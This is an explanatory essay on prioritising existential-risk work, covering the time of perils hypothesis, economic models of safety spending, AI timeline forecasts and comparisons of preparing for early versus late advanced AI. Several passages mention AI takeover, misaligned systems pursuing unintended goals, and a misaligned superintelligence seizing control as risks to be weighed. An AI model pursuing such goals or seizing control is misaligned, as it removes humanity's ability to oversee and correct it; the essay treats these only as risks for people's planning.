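Dangerous new technologies may eventually run out. Ord uses the term "technological maturity" for a state in which people have developed all the major technologies that are possible and have survived them. Nobody has a good estimate of how many dangerous technologies humanity would have to survive first, but there could be many. If there were twenty, each with an independent 1 per cent chance of causing extinction, humanity's chance of reaching maturity would be about 82 per cent. With 500, it would be less than 1 per cent.

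Settling other planets or star systems could also lower the risk, since people elsewhere could survive a disaster in one place. Thorstad grants that this would help against natural dangers such as asteroids. But Ord puts all natural risk over the next century at about one in 10,000, a tiny part of his estimate for total existential risk. A hostile AI or an engineered disease that had killed everyone on Earth could probably reach a colony on Mars. Settlements around distant stars would be harder to reach, but they probably won't exist for many millennia, and if the time of perils lasted that long, few people would be left to benefit from them.

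Later risks could even be larger. Every civilisation may eventually invent a weapon against which no defence works, which would also help explain why astronomers have found no sign of other civilisations. If the risk in Sittler's example rose from 10 to 50 per cent a century after ten centuries, halving this century's risk would add about 0.35 centuries. That is far less than the 19.7 centuries it would add if a safe period followed, but not much less than the half century it would add if the risk stayed constant.

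### Whether later people will pay for safety

Later people will probably be richer, and there is an economic argument that richer people will choose to be safer. As a person gets richer, each extra unit of consumption adds less to her life, while the life she could lose becomes more valuable to her. She therefore has reason to spend a growing share of her income on staying alive.

Aschenbrenner and Trammell (2024), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, apply this argument to a whole civilisation. They conclude that if society chooses its policies well, existential risk will rise at first as technology advances and later fall. They call this pattern an existential risk Kuznets curve, after a similar pattern some economists have proposed for pollution. Faster growth may raise the yearly risk for a while but lower the total risk, because humanity spends less time at each dangerous stage and becomes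 willing to pay for safety sooner.

An earlier version of the model shows what this requires. In that version, the risk at any time is proportional to

C^ε ÷ H^β,

where C is consumption, H is the output of a safety sector, and ε and β measure how strongly each affects the risk. If ε is 1 and β is ½, doubling consumption doubles the risk, and society has to quadruple its output of safety to bring the risk back down. It can do this for a long time by moving workers and researchers from one sector to the other. But Aschenbrenner, in his earlier *Existential Risk and Growth*, also found that if a larger economy makes the world much more dangerous and the returns to research diminish rapidly, it may be impossible to avert an eventual catastrophe.

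Some evidence suggests that people buy more safety as they grow richer. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) cites sharp rises in the share of spending that goes to health and in research on alternative energy. The health figures are weak evidence about existential risk, because people who pay for a heart operation receive most of the benefit themselves. Energy research is a closer comparison, since much of the benefit goes to strangers, but countries also invest in it to sell the technology and avoid importing fuel.

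Thorstad considers the economic argument one of the best for the time of perils hypothesis, but he doubts two of its assumptions. The first, made in the earlier version of the model, is that consumption drives the risk. The people most worried about existential risk are concerned about technologies such as advanced AI and synthetic biology, and consuming less would not by itself make those technologies safe. The second is that safety technology only reduces risk. New safety technology, such as asteroid deflection, may also be dangerous.

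He also doubts that societies will choose their policies well. Protection from extinction is a global public good, so everyone benefits from it whether or not they helped to pay. A country with 5 per cent of the world's people receives about 5 per cent of the benefit of its own spending and would prefer others to pay. According to the abstract of a newer version of the model, published in Marginal Revolution's *Existential Risk and Growth* (2025), wealth increases "a planner's willingness to pay for safety". The world has no such planner, and two hundred governments that each want safety may together buy much less of it than one planner would.

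Rivalry makes the problem worse. A commenter in a forum discussion of the *Existential Risk and Economic Growth* model pointed out that a country may develop dangerous weapons because it fears conquest, however rich it is. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) likewise says that the risk will fall unless something, such as a lack of coordination, prevents it. It adds that if powerful AI systems already pursue fixed goals by the time people learn that growth is raising the risk, people might never take the measures needed to reduce it.

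Ord hopes that humanity will mature over time and become more prudent, patient and united. Thorstad replies that unity would have a limited effect. A single world state would have at most twenty times as much reason to reduce existential risk as a country with 5 per cent of the world's people has now, but the time of perils hypothesis may require the risk to fall by a factor of hundreds or thousands.

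Coordination between generations is even harder, because a generation cannot punish its successors for neglecting their share of the work. In *Three mistakes*, Thorstad imagines that people want an average risk of one in a million per century, but the present generation runs a risk of one in ten. To reach that average, about a hundred thousand later generations would have to run no risk at all. Each of those generations would also bear only a tiny part of the loss from extinction, since most of it would fall on people who came later.

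That last point is weaker than it looks, because extinction would also kill everyone alive at the time. A 1 per cent risk to eight billion people amounts to 80 million deaths on average, so even a generation that cared nothing about later ones would have good reason to spend heavily on reducing it. That reason would weaken as the risk fell. At 0.1 per cent a century, the risk would amount to about 80,000 deaths a year on average, far fewer than malaria causes now. A self-interested generation might stop there, even though reducing the risk much further could be worth a great deal to its descendants.

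The first-mover argument can still hold despite that kind of failure. To choose a danger ten years away over one eighty years away, the researcher needs to believe that people seventy years from now will work hard on a danger that threatens them and their children. She does not have to believe that later people will keep humanity safe for a hundred thousand generations. Self-interest makes that work fairly likely when the danger is visible and no country can gain by ignoring it.

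She has much less reason to rely on later people when the harm would come after their own lifetimes, or when the first country to give up a dangerous technology would fall behind its rivals. The world's record on existential risk is not reassuring either. People alive today are the later generation that someone worried about nuclear war in 1950 would have had to rely on, yet according to Ord, the world spends less on reducing existential risks than on ice cream.

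## How the arguments apply to early and late arrival of advanced AI

People now apply the two arguments mainly to advanced AI. It might arrive in two years or in thirty, and work that would be valuable on one timeline could be nearly useless on the other.

If AI companies fully automate their own research by the end of 2027, Forethought expects one of today's leading American companies to do it first, with no binding international agreements in place. Detailed plans that rely on existing safety techniques would then be very useful, while outreach to school pupils would achieve almost nothing. If it happens in 2045 instead, China is about as likely as the United States to be leading. By then, the pupils will be in mid-career, and a politician who won a junior office with a donor's help in 2026 might hold a powerful one.

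### Expected dates in 2014 and in 2026

When Ord advised people to build capacity first, the survey he relied on put the median date for roughly human-level AI at 2040, 26 years away. Cotton-Barratt, writing a year later, counted arrival by about 2035 as early and arrival in the following fifty years as late, and said almost everyone thought late arrival much more likely. His colleagues' median estimate for the ratio of the chance of early arrival to the chance of late arrival was 0.22. This means that if AI came within seventy years, it had about an 18 per cent chance of coming in the first twenty.

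An AI timeline is a forecast, ideally a probability distribution, of when AI will have transformative effects. In *Broad Timelines*, Ord cites Helen Toner's observation that a "short" timeline once meant ten to twenty years, which is what many people with "long" timelines now expect.

Leaders of AI companies give some of the earliest dates for advanced AI. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said in October 2026 that AGI could arrive in two to three years, down from the five to ten years he had given ten months earlier, according to Tom's Guide's *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028*. He has acknowledged that he meant some of his urgent language to make governments take the technology more seriously. In November, his co-founder Shane Legg raised his probability of AGI by 2028 from 50 to 65 per cent, as Inc. Russia reported.

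Daniel Kokotajlo, a prominent forecaster of early arrival, has a median date of 2030 for AI that is at least as good as top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. Ord's median is 2038 for transformative AI, by which he means AI that is doubling the rate of scientific and technological progress and could take over the world if it were misaligned (pursuing goals its makers did not intend). Both men are very unsure. Kokotajlo gives a 10 per cent chance to dates more than about 25 years away, and Ord gives the same chance to dates more than a century away.

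The Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel expects AGI much later, with a median date of 2050 assuming it arrives this century (Lee 2026, *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까*). The panel's definition is demanding, requiring roughly that AI outperform professionals in the top tenth at non-physical work, at no more than five times the cost of a human. Lee contrasts this with the *State of AI Report*, which predicted AGI in 2027 without defining it, so nobody can be sure how to score the prediction.

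The panel's slow forecast puts advanced AI 24 years away, slightly closer than the median Ord used in 2014. Someone who accepts that forecast today is therefore in much the same position as Ord was then, and has the same reasons to put capacity building first.

Some evidence suggests that forecasts of slow AI progress have been too slow. *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) compared forecasts with 18 months of actual progress. Superforecasters and the general public underestimated progress most, AI experts less so, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Todd found that his own forecasts from March 2025 were also too slow.

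But 18 months is a short test, and someone who correctly predicts next year's AI systems may still be wrong about how much remains to be discovered. Cybernews surveyed 103 AI researchers in October 2026, and 52 per cent thought AGI would need a fundamental breakthrough. According to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*, 22 per cent of the same group thought AGI already existed, and another 24 per cent expected it within two years. The survey is too small to settle the question, but it shows how much researchers disagree.

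### Cotton-Barratt's model with the odds of 2026

Cotton-Barratt's first model multiplies the relative likelihood of early AI by two other ratios, one for the relevance of present work and one for the total work each problem will receive. The calculation below adapts his model by changing only the relative likelihood, and keeps his median figures of 1.5 and 10 for the other two ratios.

The table's percentages for Kokotajlo and Ord come from smooth curves drawn through their published medians and ranges. For the expert panel, only the median is published, and the 5 per cent chance by 2030 is a guess. The last two columns give the value of work on early AI relative to work on late AI, where "early" means by 2046 in the first of these columns and by 2030 in the second.

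| Forecast | By 2030 | 2031–2046 | 2047–2096 | Early means by 2046 | Early means by 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert panel | 5% | 40% | 55% | 12 | 0.8 |
| Ord | 20% | 42% | 24% | 39 | 4.5 |
| Kokotajlo | 50% | 37% | 11% | 119 | 16 |

The 2015 figure was 3.3. With the same twenty-year cut-off, early AI now comes out well ahead on every forecast, including the slow one. This result gives very little guidance, because nearly everyone in the current debate is preparing for AI that would arrive before 2046. Cotton-Barratt invited readers to move the cut-off, and 2030 is now more useful because people disagree mainly about whether to prepare for the next few years or for the 2030s and 2040s.

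With that dividing line, Ord's odds give 4.5, close to the 2015 result. He gives AI in the next five years somewhat higher odds, relative to later AI, than Cotton-Barratt's colleagues gave AI in the next twenty. The expert panel's odds narrowly favour late AI. Disagreement about when AI will arrive can therefore reverse the answer. This was hardly possible in 2015, when even the lowest of the eight estimates of relative likelihood left early AI ahead.

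Work on early AI is probably also more relevant now than it was then, because researchers can experiment on systems that may resemble the dangerous ones and have a good idea of which companies and countries will build them. In 2015 they had to guess nearly all of this. The relevance ratio may therefore be above 1.5 today.

The work ratio is harder to judge. If work on AI safety grows at a steady rate, the ratio depends only on that rate and the gap between the two arrival dates. Forethought puts the historical growth of the effective altruism community at 10 to 25 per cent a year. Growth at those rates would multiply the total work by 6.7 to 87 over twenty years, but by only 2.6 to 9.3 over ten. The work ratio for arrival in 2039 compared with 2029 would therefore be below 10. With a ratio of 2.6, the result from Ord's odds falls from 4.5 to about 1.2.

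Cotton-Barratt also suspected that people avoided work on early AI for fear of looking silly. That fear must be weaker now that the heads of large companies talk about AGI within three years. If it was the main cause of the neglect, the work is probably much less neglected now.

### Forethought's comparison of 2027, 2035 and 2045

In a January 2026 research note, Forethought compares how much a given effort would achieve if AI research were fully automated by the end of 2027, 2035 or 2045. It calls this leverage, and calls the three scenarios short, medium and long timelines. The comparison leaves out how likely each scenario is.

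In the 2027 scenario, AI improves very suddenly in a world much like the present one. People working on AI safety have plenty of money from investments in AI companies, but too little time to spend most of it well. In the 2035 scenario, governments and businesses have had a decade to get used to AI, and progress after automation is probably slower. In the 2045 scenario, it is probably slower still, and people may be able to use large amounts of human-level AI labour before anything more powerful exists.

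Forethought then separates two ways to do good. One is to reduce the risk of an AI takeover, in which AI systems seize control from humanity. The other is to make the future better if no takeover happens, for example by preventing a small group from using AI to stage a coup. The values are

takeover work = reduction in takeover risk × value of a future without takeover,

other work = improvement in that future × chance of avoiding takeover.

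Work to prevent AI takeover is more valuable when dictatorship is likely to be avoided, and vice versa. Preventing a takeover achieves little if a dictator would control the future anyway, and a plan to prevent dictatorship is useless if AI systems take over first.

To estimate how good a future without takeover would be, two people listed as Mia and Will each guessed four probabilities for each date. Each probability is conditional on the earlier conditions in the list being met. The table gives Mia's guess first and Will's second.

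| Condition for a very good future | 2027 | 2035 | 2045 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fewer than twenty people do not end up controlling nearly everything | 76% / 80% | 80% / 87% | 75% / 80% |
| No other global catastrophe | 97% / 99% | 96% / 97% | 95% / 96% |
| Enough powerful people have good values | 57% / 16% | 65% / 20% | 55% / 14% |
| People reflect well and reach good compromises | 50% / 35% | 55% / 42% | 40% / 40% |
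| **Published product** | **0.21 / 0.044** | **0.27 / 0.068** | **0.14 / 0.043** |

On these figures, a future without takeover is worth more if automation comes in 2035 than if it comes in 2027 or 2045. Compared with 2027, it is worth 29 per cent more on Mia's guesses and 54 per cent more on Will's. Compared with 2045, it is worth 93 per cent more on Mia's and 58 per cent more on Will's. Forethought rounds these ranges to 30–50 and 55–90 per cent. The second range seems to contain a small mistake, since Mia's four guesses for 2045 multiply to 0.16, not 0.14. Correcting it lowers her 93 per cent to about 75.

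Mia's reasoning about concentrated power explains why the middle date does best. For 2027, she gives the United States an 85 per cent chance of gaining a decisive advantage over every other country and a 22 per cent chance of a coup if it does, which contributes 19 percentage points of risk. China contributes only five points, because she gives it a 10 per cent chance of a decisive advantage and roughly even odds that a tiny group would then hold all the power. For 2045, the American contribution falls to about 2.5 points and the Chinese contribution rises to 25.

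Mia and Will both favour 2035 over 2045 in their guesses, but for different reasons. Mia does so mainly because she expects people to reflect and compromise better, and Will mainly because he expects those in power to have better values. Will's totals are much lower, mainly because he thinks good enough values are far rarer than Mia does. Their agreement on the ranking is only weak support for it.

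The ranking still affects the value of takeover work. Suppose the future is worth 50 per cent more in the 2035 scenario, and someone could reduce takeover risk by one percentage point there. To do more good in the 2027 scenario, they would have to reduce the risk by more than 1.5 points. Forethought thinks that experienced people who can start at once may well manage this, so it favours the early scenario for them. It favours dates closer to 2035 for funders, because they would have longer to spend their money and might be able to hire almost unlimited numbers of AI workers.

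For work on improving a future without takeover, Forethought tentatively favours focusing on scenarios where advanced AI arrives more than ten years from now, such as in 2045. Takeover is less likely by default when society has longer to prepare, so improvements to the future are more likely to matter. Forethought is unsure whether later arrival also offers better opportunities to make them. People will understand the problems better by then, but those who worry about neglected issues, such as the welfare of digital minds, probably have more influence over AI companies now than they will in 2045.

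Forethought calls the note rough and says its assumptions are too strong. Mia and Will had expected the latest date to be best until they thought about China's growing influence. They consider the method more important than the numbers.

This comparison leaves out likelihood, so anyone applying it has to factor in how likely each arrival date is. If a researcher thinks automation around 2035 is twice as likely as automation by 2027 and would lead to a future 40 per cent better, she should prepare for 2027 only if she could reduce takeover risk at least 2.8 times as much in that case.

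### Ord's case for planning around a broad range of dates

In *Broad Timelines*, Ord argues that most people should stop trying to decide whether AI will come early or late. Well-informed experts disagree too much for anyone to be confident in a narrow range, and most of them give wide ranges. Kokotajlo's distribution implies a 28 per cent chance of transformative AI during the present US presidential term, 35 per cent in the next, 13 per cent in the one after that and 24 per cent later still. Planning only for the most likely term would mean ignoring a 65 per cent chance that it arrives at another time.

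Ord warns that a minister may misuse this uncertainty by planning around whichever credible date is most convenient, like a mayor who hears that a volcano has a 20 per cent chance of erupting next year and plans as if it won't. He also warns that a government may wait until the date is clear, by which time only crude emergency measures will be left.

He recommends a hedge towards early arrival, but he also defends projects that take years to produce results. One example is writing a book, which he thinks needs about five years to have much influence. He gives transformative AI a one-in-five chance of arriving in that time, so the book keeps 80 per cent of the value it would have with no deadline. He guesses that if a person's best option takes five to ten years to produce results, it will still be her best option about half the time after she allows for AI timelines.

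The 80 per cent figure accounts only for the chance that the book will come too late. If effort achieves three times as much when AI comes early, the 20 per cent chance of early arrival has a weight of 0.6, and the 80 per cent chance of later arrival has a weight of 0.8. The book then misses about 43 per cent of the weighted total, rather than 20 per cent. Ord recognises that the present neglect of direct work sometimes matters more than the risk of finishing too late. Writing the book would therefore still be better than direct work if it looked several times as valuable before this weighting, but not if it looked only slightly more valuable.

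Ord points out that by 2035 other companies may lead the industry, AI may use different techniques, and high unemployment may have changed what voters will accept. People preparing for advanced AI to arrive that late should therefore rely less on plans that depend on today's companies and politicians. They should also avoid claims that would discredit them if AI has still not transformed the world by then.

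One commenter on the essay accepted the broad distribution but still thought most people should focus on early arrival. One of the commenter's reasons was that such work usually remains useful if AI comes late, while work aimed at late arrival is less useful if AI comes early.

The case for work aimed at early arrival depends on how much of its value carries over if AI comes late. Suppose that early arrival has a one-in-five chance, that work aimed at late arrival achieves nothing if AI comes early, and that effort has the same leverage in both cases. Work aimed at early arrival is then better only if it keeps more than 75 per cent of its value when AI comes late, since 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.75 = 0.8. If effort has three times the leverage in the early case, the threshold falls to 25 per cent.

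A 25 per cent carry-over seems achievable for general skills. It is less plausible for work tied to one company's systems or one president's policies, and Ord's description of 2035 gives reason to expect much of that work to become useless. Forethought adds that some work to prepare for late arrival also has to begin now.

Another commenter doubted that people concerned about AI are already hedging well. Many of them research problems other than alignment (making AI systems pursue the goals people intend), and that research will take years to have any effect, which would be too late if AI comes soon. The commenter had seen almost no reports on how to solve those problems in that case.

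### Weighting dates by leverage

A post on the blog Multiplier turns these considerations into explicit weights. It starts from when people will make the most important decisions about AI, rather than when AI will reach some level of ability. The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt gives an even chance that AI research will be fully automated by March 2031. But he assigns 40 per cent of the total importance of all decisions to those made after 2036, since many choices about how to use powerful AI will come after it exists.

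The post then multiplies the importance of decisions before 2029 by three, and of those after 2036 by one third, to allow for leverage.

| Period | Share of decision importance | Weight | Share after weighting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before 2029 | 15% | 3 | 44% |
| 2029–2032 | 25% | 1 | 24% |
| 2033–2036 | 20% | 1 | 19% |
| After 2036 | 40% | 1/3 | 13% |

The weights come from the median answers to a slightly different question in a 2024 internal survey by the grant-maker Coefficient Giving, and the post admits they may be completely wrong. They imply that effort has nine times as much leverage before 2029 as after 2036. Cotton-Barratt's medians for relevance and total work imply a ratio of fifteen between early and late AI. The two figures are fairly close, but both rest on a few people's guesses.

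The post gives the example of someone deciding whether to spend 2027 and 2028 on a master's degree in public policy. The degree would make her 40 per cent more effective until the end of 2036 and have no effect afterwards. Without the weights, working straight away lets her influence decisions with 60 per cent of the total importance. If she takes the degree, she misses the first 15 per cent but is 1.4 times as effective for the next 45, which is worth 63, so the degree is slightly better. With the weights, working straight away is worth 87 and the degree about 61.

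With the other weights unchanged, working now is better whenever the weight on the years before 2029 is above 1.2, not only when it is three. So for someone who thinks those years have even moderately more leverage, working now is better than taking this degree. If a degree doubled her effectiveness, working now would be at least as good only if the weight were three or more.

### Leaving later problems to AI systems

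The first-mover argument depends on later people being able to deal with later risks. If AI systems learn to do research well, they may do most of that later work, and they may be available within a few years.

MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, consider an extreme version of this idea, in which a sceptic argues that only alignment needs work now. The sceptic reasons that a misaligned superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human, will take over and make all other preparation irrelevant, while people can ask an aligned one to solve their remaining problems.

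They accept this reasoning for some problems. If AI is about to make drug discovery much faster, for example, searching for new drugs by hand today will help only until the AI arrives.

Suppose people will have done 1,000 years of work on a problem by its deadline, and AI systems could add the equivalent of another 100,000. With logarithmic returns, this AI work would make an extra year of human work worth only about a hundredth as much. But the AI systems have to be trustworthy and arrive in time. If there is only an even chance of that, the extra year's expected value falls only by about half, because the year keeps its full value if the help doesn't come.

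Some early work also becomes more valuable when AI labour is plentiful. A better method of checking results that made the AI systems' research one per cent more useful would be worth as much as 1,000 more years of work. The extreme case is making the first AI systems that do research trustworthy, because everything people hand over to them depends on it.

MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that other problems can't wait for superintelligence either. A group might use AI of intermediate ability to seize control of a country. More powerful systems that came later wouldn't help remove them, because the same people would control those systems. This danger probably comes before AI takeover, since AI systems can take over more easily with the help of people who already have some power.

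Some opportunities also close early. Governments are now setting norms for autonomous weapons, and expect to make major new agreements about outer space by around 2027. The last important space treaty has stood almost unchanged for nearly sixty years. AI may not be able to speed up negotiations, elections and training much, so if the wrong people are in office when superintelligence arrives, there may be no time to replace them.

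One kind of agreement is possible only while nobody knows which country will develop superintelligence first. The United States and China could each promise that, if it wins, it will respect the other's sovereignty and share the benefits. A country might reasonably prefer a guaranteed 20 per cent of the world's resources to a 20 per cent chance of having all of them. Once a country has won, it has no reason to make such a promise and might have little reason to keep one it made earlier. The agreement would therefore need a way to bind the winner, and MacAskill and Moorhouse claim only that this is possible in principle.

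For other problems, the best early work may be to gain time. A temporary ban on sending probes to settle other star systems would postpone the question of who should own those systems until people had better advice. Early work can also make that advice available sooner. Procurement rules or worries about data privacy may prevent officials from using advanced AI at a critical moment, and people can start addressing both now.

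*Short Timelines Don't Devalue Long Horizon Research*, a 2025 post, defends some theoretical alignment research that might take people decades to finish, such as the study of how an ideal agent would make decisions. The post argues that even if advanced AI comes soon, partial results are worth having because people could ask AI systems to continue the research from there. Without such results, people would have to rely more on the AI systems' own judgment about which questions to pursue.

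One commenter objected that early arrival would still reduce the value of such research by a factor of about ten, since the same researchers could be working on the safety of existing systems or on policy. If the theory is mistaken, handing it over could also misdirect a great deal of AI labour. The commenter also suspected motivated reasoning, because the argument gives theorists a reason to carry on with what they were already doing.

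Another objection was that the leaders of AI companies may never assign AI labour to a line of research they don't think is promising. A second commenter replied that outside researchers could use publicly available models. That would work only while companies keep selling access to their best models, and others expected companies to reserve more computing power for their own research or to restrict access for security reasons.

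These objections are weaker for work that takes a long time however capable the researcher is. One commenter gave the example of research on ageing, much of which involves tracking slow changes in the same people over many years. An AI system that arrives in 2035 could analyse the records from such a study in a day, but only if somebody had started keeping them long before.
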